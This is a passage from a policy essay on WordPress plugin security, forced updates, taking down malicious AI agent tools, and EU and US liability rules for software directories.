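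Many of the slowest publishers have probably stopped working on their plugins. A developer writes a free plugin, changes jobs and stops checking the email account given on the listing. The plugin still works, so its users see no reason to replace it. WordPress.org puts a warning on a listing if the developer hasn't marked the plugin as tested with recent versions of WordPress, but people who installed the plugin years ago rarely look at the listing. Letting a new developer adopt the plugin may get the flaw fixed, but it also lets a stranger send updates to the plugin's users, as happened with event-stream. For a simple flaw in an abandoned plugin, it would be safer for the directory's staff to publish a minimal fix.

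Bug bounties do more to find flaws than to fix them. Wordfence (2024) found that disclosures more than doubled in 2023 but that very few of the flaws had much impact. Some researchers were promoting themselves by reporting minor flaws in bulk. Wordfence therefore started a bounty programme that pays the most for the most serious flaws. The programme doesn't pay the developer of a free plugin, who still has the extra work of fixing the flaws.

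Managed disclosure programmes take on some of that work. Patchstack runs a free one. Its staff check incoming reports, discard invalid ones and advise developers on fixes. More than 1,000 plugin vendors use Patchstack as their security contact. AI-written junk reports make this service more valuable, and European rules are pushing commercial publishers to have something like it. Patchstack benefits too, because it learns of flaws early and sells protection against them. These programmes still can't get a fix from a developer who never answers.

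### How Drupal handles its modules

Drupal, another free system for building websites, is more explicit about which add-ons its security team supports. Its security advisory policy covers a contributed module, Drupal's equivalent of a plugin, only if the maintainer has received permission to opt in, and it covers only stable releases. Each module's page shows whether it is covered. For uncovered modules or releases, the team doesn't coordinate private fixes, and people can discuss flaws in public.

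When someone reports a flaw in a covered module, the team works privately with the maintainer and publishes the fix and the advisory together, normally on a Wednesday so that administrators know when to look. If the maintainer doesn't respond, the team marks the module as unsupported and advises owners to uninstall it. Another developer can then apply to take it over.

Under the policy, owners can find out before they install a module whether anyone has agreed to deal with security reports. The policy doesn't make modules safer to begin with, since coverage isn't an audit, and it leaves many modules out. A directory of agent tools could copy it with little effort by labelling tools whose publishers have promised to answer reports within a set time, and removing the label if they don't. With tens of thousands of skills, that would be more realistic than an implied promise to look after all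 of them.

Even good advisories are not enough if owners have to act on them by hand, because attackers can exploit a flaw within hours and few owners can respond that fast. After disclosing a serious flaw in Drupal's core program in October 2014, the Drupal security team told owners to assume that attackers had compromised any Drupal 7 site not patched within seven hours of the announcement.

### Automatic and forced updates

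WordPress began installing security releases of its core program automatically with version 3.7, in October 2013. The project later sent a set of security fixes to every version since 3.7 (WordPress, 2022), and an August 2025 maintenance release still updated versions back to 4.7 (WordPress, 2025). The project calls such updates a courtesy, because it officially supports only the latest version.

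Larger updates also spread quickly now. WordPress' *WP23* (2026) reports that 46% of WordPress sites were running version 7.0 within seven days of its release. However, *20i finds 88% of WordPress sites running outdated software as attacks rise* (Rijo, 2026) covers an analysis of 44 million sites. The two figures may be compatible, since a site can count as outdated when it is only one small release behind. WordPress published two security releases within five days that September, so even a careful owner's site could have been out of date for a while.

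Owners choose whether their plugins update automatically, but WordPress.org can override that choice in an emergency. In February 2022 it forced an update of UpdraftPlus, a backup plugin with about three million installations, because a flaw let any logged-in user download a site's backups. Download statistics showed that about 1.7 million sites took the new version in one day. In 2023 WordPress.org forced an update of Jetpack, which had five million installations. TechRadar's *WordPress force installs update on 5 million sites following security worry* (2023) quotes Jetpack's developers as saying they had prepared a patched version of every release since 2.0. Sites could therefore get the fix without years of new features, which makes a forced update much less likely to break something.

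Automatic updates can still go wrong. In March 2026, WordPress had to release version 6.9.4 a day after 6.9.2 and 6.9.3 because some of the security fixes were incomplete (WordPress, 2026). Version 6.9.3 had addressed a separate bug in how some sites loaded their templates. Members of the security team reviewed what had happened, aiming to maintain users' trust in minor releases (WordPress, 2026). They are right to worry, because an owner whose site breaks overnight may turn off automatic updates and then miss the next urgent fix.

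### The wp2shell flaw

The largest recent test of forced updates came in July 2026, with a pair of flaws in the WordPress core program known as wp2shell. Together they let a stranger take over a standard WordPress site without a password. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found the combination using OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026). WordPress (2026) also credits a separate team with reporting one of the two flaws. The full attack worked only on versions 6.9 and 7.0, so some sites still running older versions were safer than sites that had been kept up to date.

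Before the announcement, WordPress's security team privately told hosting companies and content delivery networks how to block the attack. Mullenweg wrote in ma.tt's *Important Security Update* (2026) that this protected "the vast majority" of sites before the update went out. On Friday 17 July, WordPress released fixes for three branches of the program and forced the update on affected sites.

Wordfence withheld the technical details that day to give sites time to update. This gained little time, since attackers were already using wp2shell, the core flaw, 90 minutes after the release. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), working attack code circulated over the weekend, before Searchlight Cyber published its full explanation on Monday.

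There is no reliable count of how many sites the forced update fixed. Сизов (2026), in *Хакери використовують помилки WordPress, ставлячи під загрозу мільйони вебсайтів*, reports that Daniel Card, a security consultant, looked at about 3,500 WordPress sites a few days later and estimated that fewer than 15% were vulnerable. The article extrapolates this to about 90 million sites worldwide, which is almost certainly too high because it would require about 600 million WordPress sites in all. WordPress said that 46% of its sites amounted to "tens of millions", which implies a total of fewer than about 220 million, and 15% of that is at most 33 million.

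In an audit that ended on 7 August, Canadian Web Hosting (2026) found that about 5% of the installations on its shared servers needed patching. The other 95% included sites on versions that never had the flaw, so the audit doesn't show how many sites the forced update fixed. In *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026), Wordfence expects that most sites were no longer vulnerable. That seems right, but even a small share of WordPress sites is a very large number.

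WordPress couldn't update some sites itself because their hosts control the core program's files. The University of Michigan's *Update WordPress to address security vulnerabilities* warned that two of the university's hosting environments would not update automatically. One used Pantheon, a hosting company whose customers apply such updates themselves, and Pantheon's *WordPress 7.0.2 Security Release now available* (2026) asked them to do so. WordPress VIP (2026), by contrast, patched every affected site on its platform and told customers they didn't need to do anything. An operator should find out before an emergency which installations it can't update, and agree with their hosts on who will update them.

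Other owners had turned off automatic updates but woke up to find version 7.0.2 installed, according to TIC's en la Web's *Wp2shell y la actualización forzada* (2026), which describes its author's clients. This is one practitioner's account, and a host may have made the change in some cases. The author considers the forced update necessary but opaque, which is fair. A hijacked site also harms its visitors, so the owner's preference shouldn't be decisive when a flaw is this serious. But the owner should get a message explaining what changed and why.

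Emergencies like this may become more common. *AI finds WordPress flaws faster, NZ sites must patch in hours* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that WordPress fixed 34 vulnerabilities in its core software through six security releases between mid-July and 6 October 2026, and that AI helped find many of them. Patchstack counted only six core vulnerabilities in all of 2025. At the end of October, attackers were already trying to exploit another newly patched flaw, according to *Fresh WordPress Vulnerability in Attackers' Crosshairs* (Arghire, 2026).

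### Firewalls as a stopgap

A firewall can protect a site that hasn't updated yet, but hosting companies' defences did poorly in Patchstack's tests. They blocked 26% of attacks in a test that covered a wide set of flaws, including generic ones. An earlier test, which used only WordPress flaws that criminals were known to exploit, found that 12% of attacks were blocked. Similar products performed very differently across hosts, probably because the hosts had configured them differently.

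These figures may favor Patchstack's own competing product, since Patchstack chose the attacks. The company also has data from wp2shell that seems to conflict with Mullenweg's reassurance. *Ninety minutes* (Jong, 2026) reports that Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts in the first days, all aimed at sites still running a vulnerable version. Any network firewall in front of those sites had let the requests through. The two accounts can both be true, because the 65,000 are requests, not sites, and some of the sites may have had no network firewall.

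Jong found that a small change to the attack request could evade nearly all the early firewall rules for wp2shell, including Patchstack's own. Patchstack privately warned other security companies and the WordPress security team before publishing this, but attackers had started using such requests by 21 July. The rules had still protected most sites for four days, long enough for a forced update to arrive.

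Broader blocking can break legitimate features. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) notes that shutting off the vulnerable function completely would break WordPress's editor. Protection can also depend on whether the owner pays. Wordfence gave paying customers a rule for wp2shell on the day of the release and scheduled it for free users 30 days later. Attackers used the flaw within hours, so free users had to rely on the update for protection.

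### What closure and a forced update leave behind

When WordPress.org closes a plugin, installed copies keep running, and WordPress has traditionally not told site owners. The dashboard shows no available update, just as it does for a healthy plugin, so an owner may learn of the closure only from a security product or a visit to the plugin directory. Silence can be reasonable when a flaw is secret and has no fix, because a notice would point attackers to it. That reason doesn't apply to a backdoor, since the attacker already knows about it and the owner needs to act.

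The plugin team was more open in the Essential Plugin case, where its dashboard notice reached at least one owner. After that notice, Austin Ginder of Anchor Hosting began an investigation that showed how much a forced update can miss.

WordPress.org's forced update disabled the function the plugin used to contact the buyer's server, but the malware had already written itself into the site's main configuration file, which plugin updates don't normally touch. Ginder compared daily backups and found that the file had grown from about 3,300 bytes to 9,500 on 6 April 2026, two days before the update. The site kept serving spam to Google's crawler after the plugin was harmless. Taking down the attacker's web domain wouldn't have helped for long, because the malware looked up its current address on a public blockchain, where the attacker could change it.

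WordPress.org could in principle have pushed an update that repaired the configuration file, since a plugin's code can usually change almost anything on a site. But that file differs from site to site, and a mistake in it takes the whole site offline. An update that checked for the injected code and warned the owner would have been safer. Ginder, who also objected that the forced update left the disabled module in place, made versions without it for the sites Anchor Hosting looks after.

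wp2shell left the same problem on a larger scale. The update closed the hole but didn't remove anyone who had already come through it. UT Austin RSOC reports that the security company watchTowr found more than 100 rogue administrator accounts on the decoy sites it runs. It advises owners to look for unknown accounts, plugins and files even on patched sites, and to replace passwords, because early attackers copied the scrambled versions that WordPress stores. A directory's notice about a serious incident should therefore say what to inspect and which credentials to replace, as well as which version to install.

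### The Advanced Custom Fields takeover

Forced updates give one organisation the power to change code on millions of sites, which makes them both useful and dangerous. An outsider might seize that power. In 2016 Wordfence reported a flaw in the update server that, according to its *Hacking 27% of the Web via WordPress Auto-Update*, could have exposed more than a quarter of the world's websites. WordPress.org fixed the flaw within hours of acknowledging the report. The organisation's own leaders might also misuse the power, as WP Engine accused Mullenweg of doing in 2024.

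Mullenweg had accused WP Engine of misusing the WordPress trademarks and contributing too little to the project. WordPress.org cut off WP Engine's access in September, and WP Engine sued Mullenweg and Automattic in early October. On 12 October WordPress.org took over the listing of Advanced Custom Fields, a WP Engine plugin with more than two million installations, and renamed it Secure Custom Fields. The listing kept its slug, so existing sites received WordPress.org's version as an ordinary update.

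Mullenweg said the new version fixed a security problem and removed sales promotions. The directory's guidelines allow WordPress.org to change a plugin without its developer's consent in the interest of public safety. WP Engine, which could no longer publish updates there, replied that it had already released a fix, that WordPress.org had created the lockout, and that nobody had ever taken an actively maintained plugin from its developer in this way.

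Public safety could have justified a small patch under the plugin's existing name, but it doesn't explain why WordPress.org renamed the plugin and removed its promotions. WordPress.org took these steps against WP Engine, which was suing WordPress.org's leader. Even if the security fix was worthwhile, people who had installed WP Engine's plugin had not agreed to switch to a different one.

In December 2024 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction ordering the defendants to restore WP Engine's access and its control of the listing while the case continued. The order was not a final judgment on the takeover. WordPress.org returned the plugin within days, and Secure Custom Fields continued as a separate listing. In September 2025 the judge dismissed some of WP Engine's claims, including extortion and antitrust claims, but let others proceed and allowed WP Engine to rewrite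 the antitrust ones. Automattic countersued over trademarks the following month.

A directory can keep the power to force updates in an emergency and make it harder to abuse. It could require two people to approve each forced update, publish the exact change with a reason, and exclude anyone in a dispute with the publisher from the decision. It could also rely more on disabling tools than on replacing them. An operator that can only disable a tool can't replace the tool's code with its own, though it can still cause a lot of disruption.

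### Who can switch off an agent tool

Several organisations each have some power to stop an agent tool from being used. A directory can delist a tool, which stops people finding it there. The official MCP Registry can do little more, since it has no connection to the applications that use the servers it lists. The AI application can do more because every call to a remote tool passes through it, and it can refuse any of them. The service behind a connector can cancel the tokens it has issued. For a local server or a skill, the user or the company's administrator usually has to act.

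| Kind of tool | Who can stop it fastest | Effect of delisting alone on existing users | Credentials to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote connector | The AI application or the linked service | None | Tokens for the linked account, and any passwords or keys the agent sent |
| Local server | The user or the company's administrator | The installed copy keeps working | Everything the program could read |
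| Skill | The user or the company's administrator | The installed copy keeps working | Everything the agent could read while using it |

The postmark-mcp case shows the limits of delisting. After Koi exposed the server, its developer deleted it from npm. That stopped new downloads, but copies already installed could still forward email. Users had to remove the server themselves and replace any password or key that had passed through their email while it was running.

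Web browsers have a better arrangement. Chrome and Firefox keep lists of malicious extensions and disable any installed copy of an extension on their list. An AI application could check its local servers and skills against such a list at every launch. It would need to recognise a skill by its files as well as its listing's name, because so many skills are copies of one another. The company that runs the list may also sell tools that compete with those on it, so it should publish its reasons for each entry and offer an appeal.

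A remote tool can keep its access to a user's data after the user disconnects it. Suppose a third party's server connects an agent to a user's calendar. The application holds a token for the server, and the server holds a separate one for the calendar. If the user removes the connector from the application, the server may still have the calendar token. The user has to cancel that token in the calendar account's settings, and a directory's notice should explain how.

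The user should remove the tool first, then anything it left behind, and change credentials last, because a malicious local server that is still running may capture the new password. On an agent's machine, the equivalent of WordPress's configuration file includes the files that hold the agent's standing instructions and memory, and the settings that list its other tools. A skill that has added a line to one of these can influence the agent long after the user deletes the skill.

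### How the mcp-remote flaw was fixed

Accidental flaws in agent tools have already tested the slower, voluntary route. In July 2025 JFrog disclosed a critical vulnerability in mcp-remote, a small program that lets AI applications built for local servers connect to remote ones. When mcp-remote connected, the server supplied the address of a sign-in page, which the program passed to the operating system without checking it properly. A malicious server could supply an address that ran commands on the user's computer. JFrog reported more than 437,000 downloads, although that figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

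JFrog reported the flaw privately, and the maintainer released a fixed version, 0.1.16, in June, about three weeks before the public announcement. But no directory could force that version onto users' machines. People whose settings fetched the latest version at each launch would have received the fix automatically, while those who had pinned an older version stayed vulnerable until they changed it. Some who had not specified a version may also have been running an old cached copy.

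A company that pins tools to approved versions therefore has to subscribe to security advisories and be able to change the approved version on every machine within hours. AI applications could warn users when an installed version has a known serious flaw, and refuse to start it if the maintainer has released a fix. These measures would have given mcp-remote users most of the protection of a forced update, without giving anyone the power to replace the tool's code.

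## Deciding who is liable when a tool causes harm

Even after a quick repair, somebody has to clean the affected machines, warn customers and answer regulators' questions. With WordPress plugins, this has usually been the site owner. Two European laws now shift part of the burden to companies that make money from software, but neither offers much help to a business whose customer data a tool has stolen.

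### Why WordPress site owners usually bear the loss

The guidelines in *The Plugin Directory* require every plugin on WordPress.org to have a licence compatible with the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use, change and share a program, but it provides the program without a warranty and leaves the cost of repairs with the user, "to the extent permitted by applicable law". A licence can't override a law that forbids such disclaimers.

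The same guidelines make developers solely responsible for what their plugins contain and do. This protects the directory more than it helps site owners, who have already accepted the developer's disclaimer. For plugins that claim to help with privacy or accessibility law, *Compliance Disclaimers* leaves site administrators responsible for compliance.

Site owners can still sue a publisher who plants a backdoor on purpose, since a warranty disclaimer is no defence to fraud. But they have to find the publisher first, and the buyer of the Essential Plugin collection went only by "Kris". Site owners and the companies that maintain their sites did the repair work.

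A regulator may also penalise the site owner. In 2018 attackers stole card details from Ticketmaster's customers by altering a chatbot that Ticketmaster ran on its payment page and that a company called Inbenta supplied. The UK's data protection regulator fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million in 2020 for failing to keep its customers' data secure. Ticketmaster blamed Inbenta and said it would appeal. The chatbot wasn't a WordPress plugin, but a shop that runs a third-party plugin on its checkout page takes much the same risk.

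### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. It applies in stages, and the revised rules on product liability take effect between those stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
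| 9 December 2026 | The revised Product Liability Directive covers products first supplied from this date |
| 11 December 2027 | The Act's main duties, including secure design, security updates and a disclosure policy |

The Act's dates have held so far. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced the start of reporting on the planned day. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary published that month, still listed December 2027 as the date for the rest of the Act.

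Under the Act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The software can be free of charge, but they must supply it as part of a commercial activity, which excludes most volunteers. A student who gives away an open-source plugin and earns nothing from it has no duties under the Act.

Many WordPress publishers fall somewhere between the student and a software company. In July 2026 the Commission published guidance on these cases, which Orrick summarises. Accepting donations doesn't make a free plugin commercial, even if they exceed costs, unless they are in practice a price. Offering separate paid support doesn't by itself make the plugin commercial either. A company that sells a "Pro" version is the manufacturer of that version and has lighter duties for a nearly identical free one, while an individual who does the same has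 no duties for the free one. However, a free plugin can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from another service.

The guidance isn't binding, and a court could be stricter. The Act's preamble lists donations and support fees that exceed costs among the possible signs of commercial activity.

The Act covers software that users download or otherwise receive to run themselves, so it usually doesn't cover a connector that runs only on its publisher's server. It does cover a server that a product needs for one of its functions, if both come from the same manufacturer. For example, if a paid local MCP server depends on its maker's own database, the Act would cover the database service too. Leaving out standalone remote connectors is odd from a security point of view, because they are the tools that directories find hardest to check.

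### Reporting an attack

Under the reporting rules, a manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, one submission through a shared platform reaches both the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

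An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product, even if no customer receives the code. The November attack on the French publisher WP Connect would seem to qualify if its plugins count as commercial, although WordPress.org stopped all nine malicious releases. A break-in at a paid plugin's update server, such as the one behind the Rank Math PRO attack in October, would also seem to qualify if the publisher sells in the EU.

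Manufacturers must also tell affected users. WP Umbrella, which sells site management software, points out that plugin developers often can't tell who their users are, because people install the plugins through WordPress.org. A directory could solve this by showing the publisher's warning in each site's dashboard. If a publisher doesn't warn its users in time, the national response team may do so, but it would have the same difficulty reaching them.

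A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules or the main security duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for a product's expected life if that is shorter. This should make it harder for them to abandon a paid plugin that people still use. But the Act only requires a company that is closing to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, so it won't produce a fix once the company has closed.

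### Where directories fit in

Under the Act, a directory becomes a distributor only if it supplies software as part of a commercial activity. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself make the directory responsible for it. A distributor must check that the manufacturer has supplied the required marking and documents, and must stop offering any product it has reason to believe breaks the security requirements. An AI company that lists tools to make its paid product more attractive may well be a distributor, but the Act doesn't settle the point.

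The Act has a separate category for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to particular free programs meant for commercial use and keep them viable. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirms that stewards must also report, to the extent that they are involved in development. Stewards can't be fined under the Act for any breach.

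It's unclear who the steward for WordPress would be. WP Umbrella suggests the role is meant for bodies like the WordPress Foundation, but argues that WordPress has no central body coordinating how plugin developers handle security reports. A steward also has to be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, but Mullenweg has said that WordPress.org belongs to him personally. Even if a foundation took over the directory, hosting 61,000 plugins might not count as supporting each one.

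A directory that changes other people's code takes on more risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially has the duties of a manufacturer for the part they changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A small security fix that doesn't change a product's purpose isn't a substantial modification, so a directory could make such a fix to an abandoned plugin without taking on these duties. Releasing a plugin under a new name, as WordPress.org did with Advanced Custom Fields, would be riskier for a commercial operator, because a distributor that puts its own name on a product becomes its manufacturer.

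### Whether plugins need a disclosure programme in 2026

Patchstack's 2026 report on WordPress security said that "every commercial WordPress plugin" would legally need a vulnerability disclosure programme that year to be available to European users. Sild (2025), the company's chief executive, had given an even earlier date. His talk announcement, *Cyber Resilience Act and WordPress*, said that many plugin authors would have to meet the first obligations by early 2026. A comment on a WordPress.org ticket, *Reporting Security vulnerabilities in plugins*, repeated that date as a requirement of European law.

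These dates are wrong. The Act requires manufacturers to have a policy for receiving and handling reports of flaws, but that requirement applies from 11 December 2027. Only the reporting duty began in 2026, in September. Plugins already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the main duties until their publishers substantially modify them, but the reporting duty covers older products too.

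The claim also overstates the requirement. A publisher will need a policy and a contact point that isn't purely automated, but not a bounty scheme or an outside company to run one. Patchstack advertises its managed programme as a way to comply with the Act, so it benefits when publishers think the deadline is close.

Still, starting early is good advice. The 24-hour period starts when a publisher learns of an attack, and a company with no way to receive reports may learn of it from its customers.

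### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The Cyber Resilience Act is mainly about duties to the authorities. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for people harmed by defective products, and member states must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. It originally covered products placed on the market after that date, while the old directive covered those placed before it, so neither covered products launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap, but the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives the original wording.

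Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software now clearly counts as a product. The preamble, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, includes software used over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers remote connectors that the Cyber Resilience Act mostly leaves out. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

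Several of the rules suit attacks on plugins well. A manufacturer can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose later if it came from an update the manufacturer controlled or from the lack of a necessary one. Nor does the manufacturer owe less because a hacker contributed to the damage. Courts will presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. After 2027 these rules may include the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. No contract can exclude this liability towards the injured person, so an "as is" clause won't protect a company that sells a defective plugin.

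But the directive compensates only certain kinds of damage, and only when individuals suffer them. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Someone can claim if a faulty tool deletes their family photographs, but a shop can't claim if the tool copies its customer list. The shop's customers probably can't either, because their data is still intact. Most attacks on agent tools so far have been thefts, so the directive will help less often than its treatment of software suggests.

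Courts have yet to settle whether a skill with no scripts, which is only English text, counts as a product. According to the same preamble, information isn't a product, and neither is the content of an e-book. A publisher could argue that such a skill is information, while an injured user could reply that an agent carries it out as a computer carries out a program. The user has the better argument, since the text has no purpose except to be carried out, but the publisher's argument isn't frivolous.

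### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let some product liability claims over a Character Technologies chatbot app proceed, without ruling on their merits. Courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract claim, and contracts between businesses usually contain a disclaimer.

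Directories have strong protection under Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating online services as the publisher of other people's content. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it in upholding the dismissal of a suit against Apple by people who had lost cryptocurrency to a fraudulent wallet app from the App Store. However, the claims based on Apple's own statements about the store's safety failed for other reasons. A directory that advertises its tools as safe may therefore take a greater legal risk than one that only lists them.

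### What a directory's terms can change

This gives operators a good reason not to overstate their checks. For example, Anthropic's caveat that "Verified" doesn't mean audited makes it harder for a user to argue that the company promised a safe tool, though it doesn't determine who pays after an attack.

Terms of service divide losses only between the parties who agree to them. A directory can require a publisher to cover its losses, but the promise is worth little if the publisher is a student or uses a false name. A business can accept a cap on what the AI provider owes it, but its customers never agreed to that cap. Before connecting a tool, a business should find out whether the publisher promises anything about updates, how much the provider would pay if its own software failed, and whether the business must reimburse the provider for what the agent does.

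The business should also expect to answer to its customers for the agent's actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to let a company blame its software.

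### Who would pay for a stolen customer list

Suppose that in 2028 a furniture shop in Dublin connects a free order-tracking tool to its AI agent. The tool is a local MCP server from the AI provider's directory. It needs only order numbers, but the shop has given the agent access to its whole customer database, and the tool can read whatever the agent can. An update to the tool then sends 8,000 customers' names, addresses and order histories to a stranger.

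| Party | Fairly settled | Open to argument |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | It has to protect its customers' data and report the breach | Whether its precautions were adequate |
| The publisher | It is liable if it stole the data on purpose | Whether it owes anything if someone else took over its account |
| The directory | Hosting alone doesn't make it a distributor | Whether listing tools for a paid AI product is a commercial supply |
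| The AI provider | It is a manufacturer of its own software | Whether it also answers for tools that connect to that software |

The shop is in the weakest position, because its customers know who it is and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to it directly. The shop normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. It must tell customers if the risk to them is high, and they can claim compensation if it broke the rules. The shop would struggle to explain why an order-tracking tool had access to every customer's address. If the tool had been able to read only order numbers, the same update would have stolen almost nothing, and the shop would have had a much better defence.

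If the publisher is a hobbyist whose account a thief took over, neither of the new European laws applies. The shop would have to show under Irish law that the hobbyist was negligent, despite the licence's disclaimer, and would be unlikely to recover much even if it won. If the publisher is a company that offers the tool to promote its paid delivery service, it has to report the attack and could face a fine. A fine wouldn't compensate the shop, which would still need a contract or a negligence claim.

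The directory's liability depends mostly on what it knew. EU law generally protects hosts from liability for illegal material until they learn of it, after which they have to act quickly. The shop would have a weak claim if the directory removed the tool an hour after the first credible report, but a far stronger one if the directory had ignored a report for a week before the shop installed the update.

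The AI provider could be liable if its own software had failed, for example by installing the update after the shop had told it to keep the old version. It is harder to say whether the tool counts as a component of the provider's product. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection. The preamble indicates that making a connection technically possible, or recommending a brand, isn't enough. A provider that tests a connector, labels it and suggests it during a conversation has arguably done more than that. This argument wouldn't help the furniture shop, because the directive doesn't cover its loss, but it could decide a case in which a tool wiped a person's files.

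### Whether directories should be liable

The best reason to make directories liable is that victims can usually find them. A directory can also spread the cost of rare attacks over many users, for instance through insurance, and is better placed than a shop to notice a bad release. If it bears none of the loss, it has less reason to pay for reviewers. The Product Liability Directive already applies mild pressure of this kind. If a consumer can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same applies to some online marketplaces, if an ordinary consumer would think the marketplace itself supplied the product. A directory that verifies its publishers' identities faces much less risk from this rule.

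Making directories strictly liable for every tool they list would do a lot of damage. If expected claims came to €100 per plugin each year (an invented figure), WordPress.org would need about €6 million a year to cover its 61,000 plugins. It would have to charge publishers or drop the plugins with few users. Volunteers would suffer even if the law exempted them, because the directory would probably ask them for insurance or a promise to cover its losses. Many would publish on their own websites instead, where nobody reviews their code.

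Liability based on knowledge can discourage directories from scanning their tools. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a distributor must stop supplying a product if information in its possession gives it reason to believe the product breaks the rules. ClawHub's automated review classed 38% of its skills as suspicious. If every such warning counted as a reason to believe, a commercial directory that scanned its tools would have to remove thousands of harmless ones, so its lawyers might advise it to stop scanning. Courts and regulators should instead ask whether the directory had a credible, specific report and how long it took to act.

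A commercial directory should therefore pay when it keeps distributing a tool after such a report or advertises a check it didn't carry out. It shouldn't have to pay for every backdoor that an honest review misses. WordPress.org's quick closure of the video plugin in July 2026 would have met this standard. A commercial directory that removed a publicly reported malicious skill as slowly as ClawHub did would be more likely to be liable.
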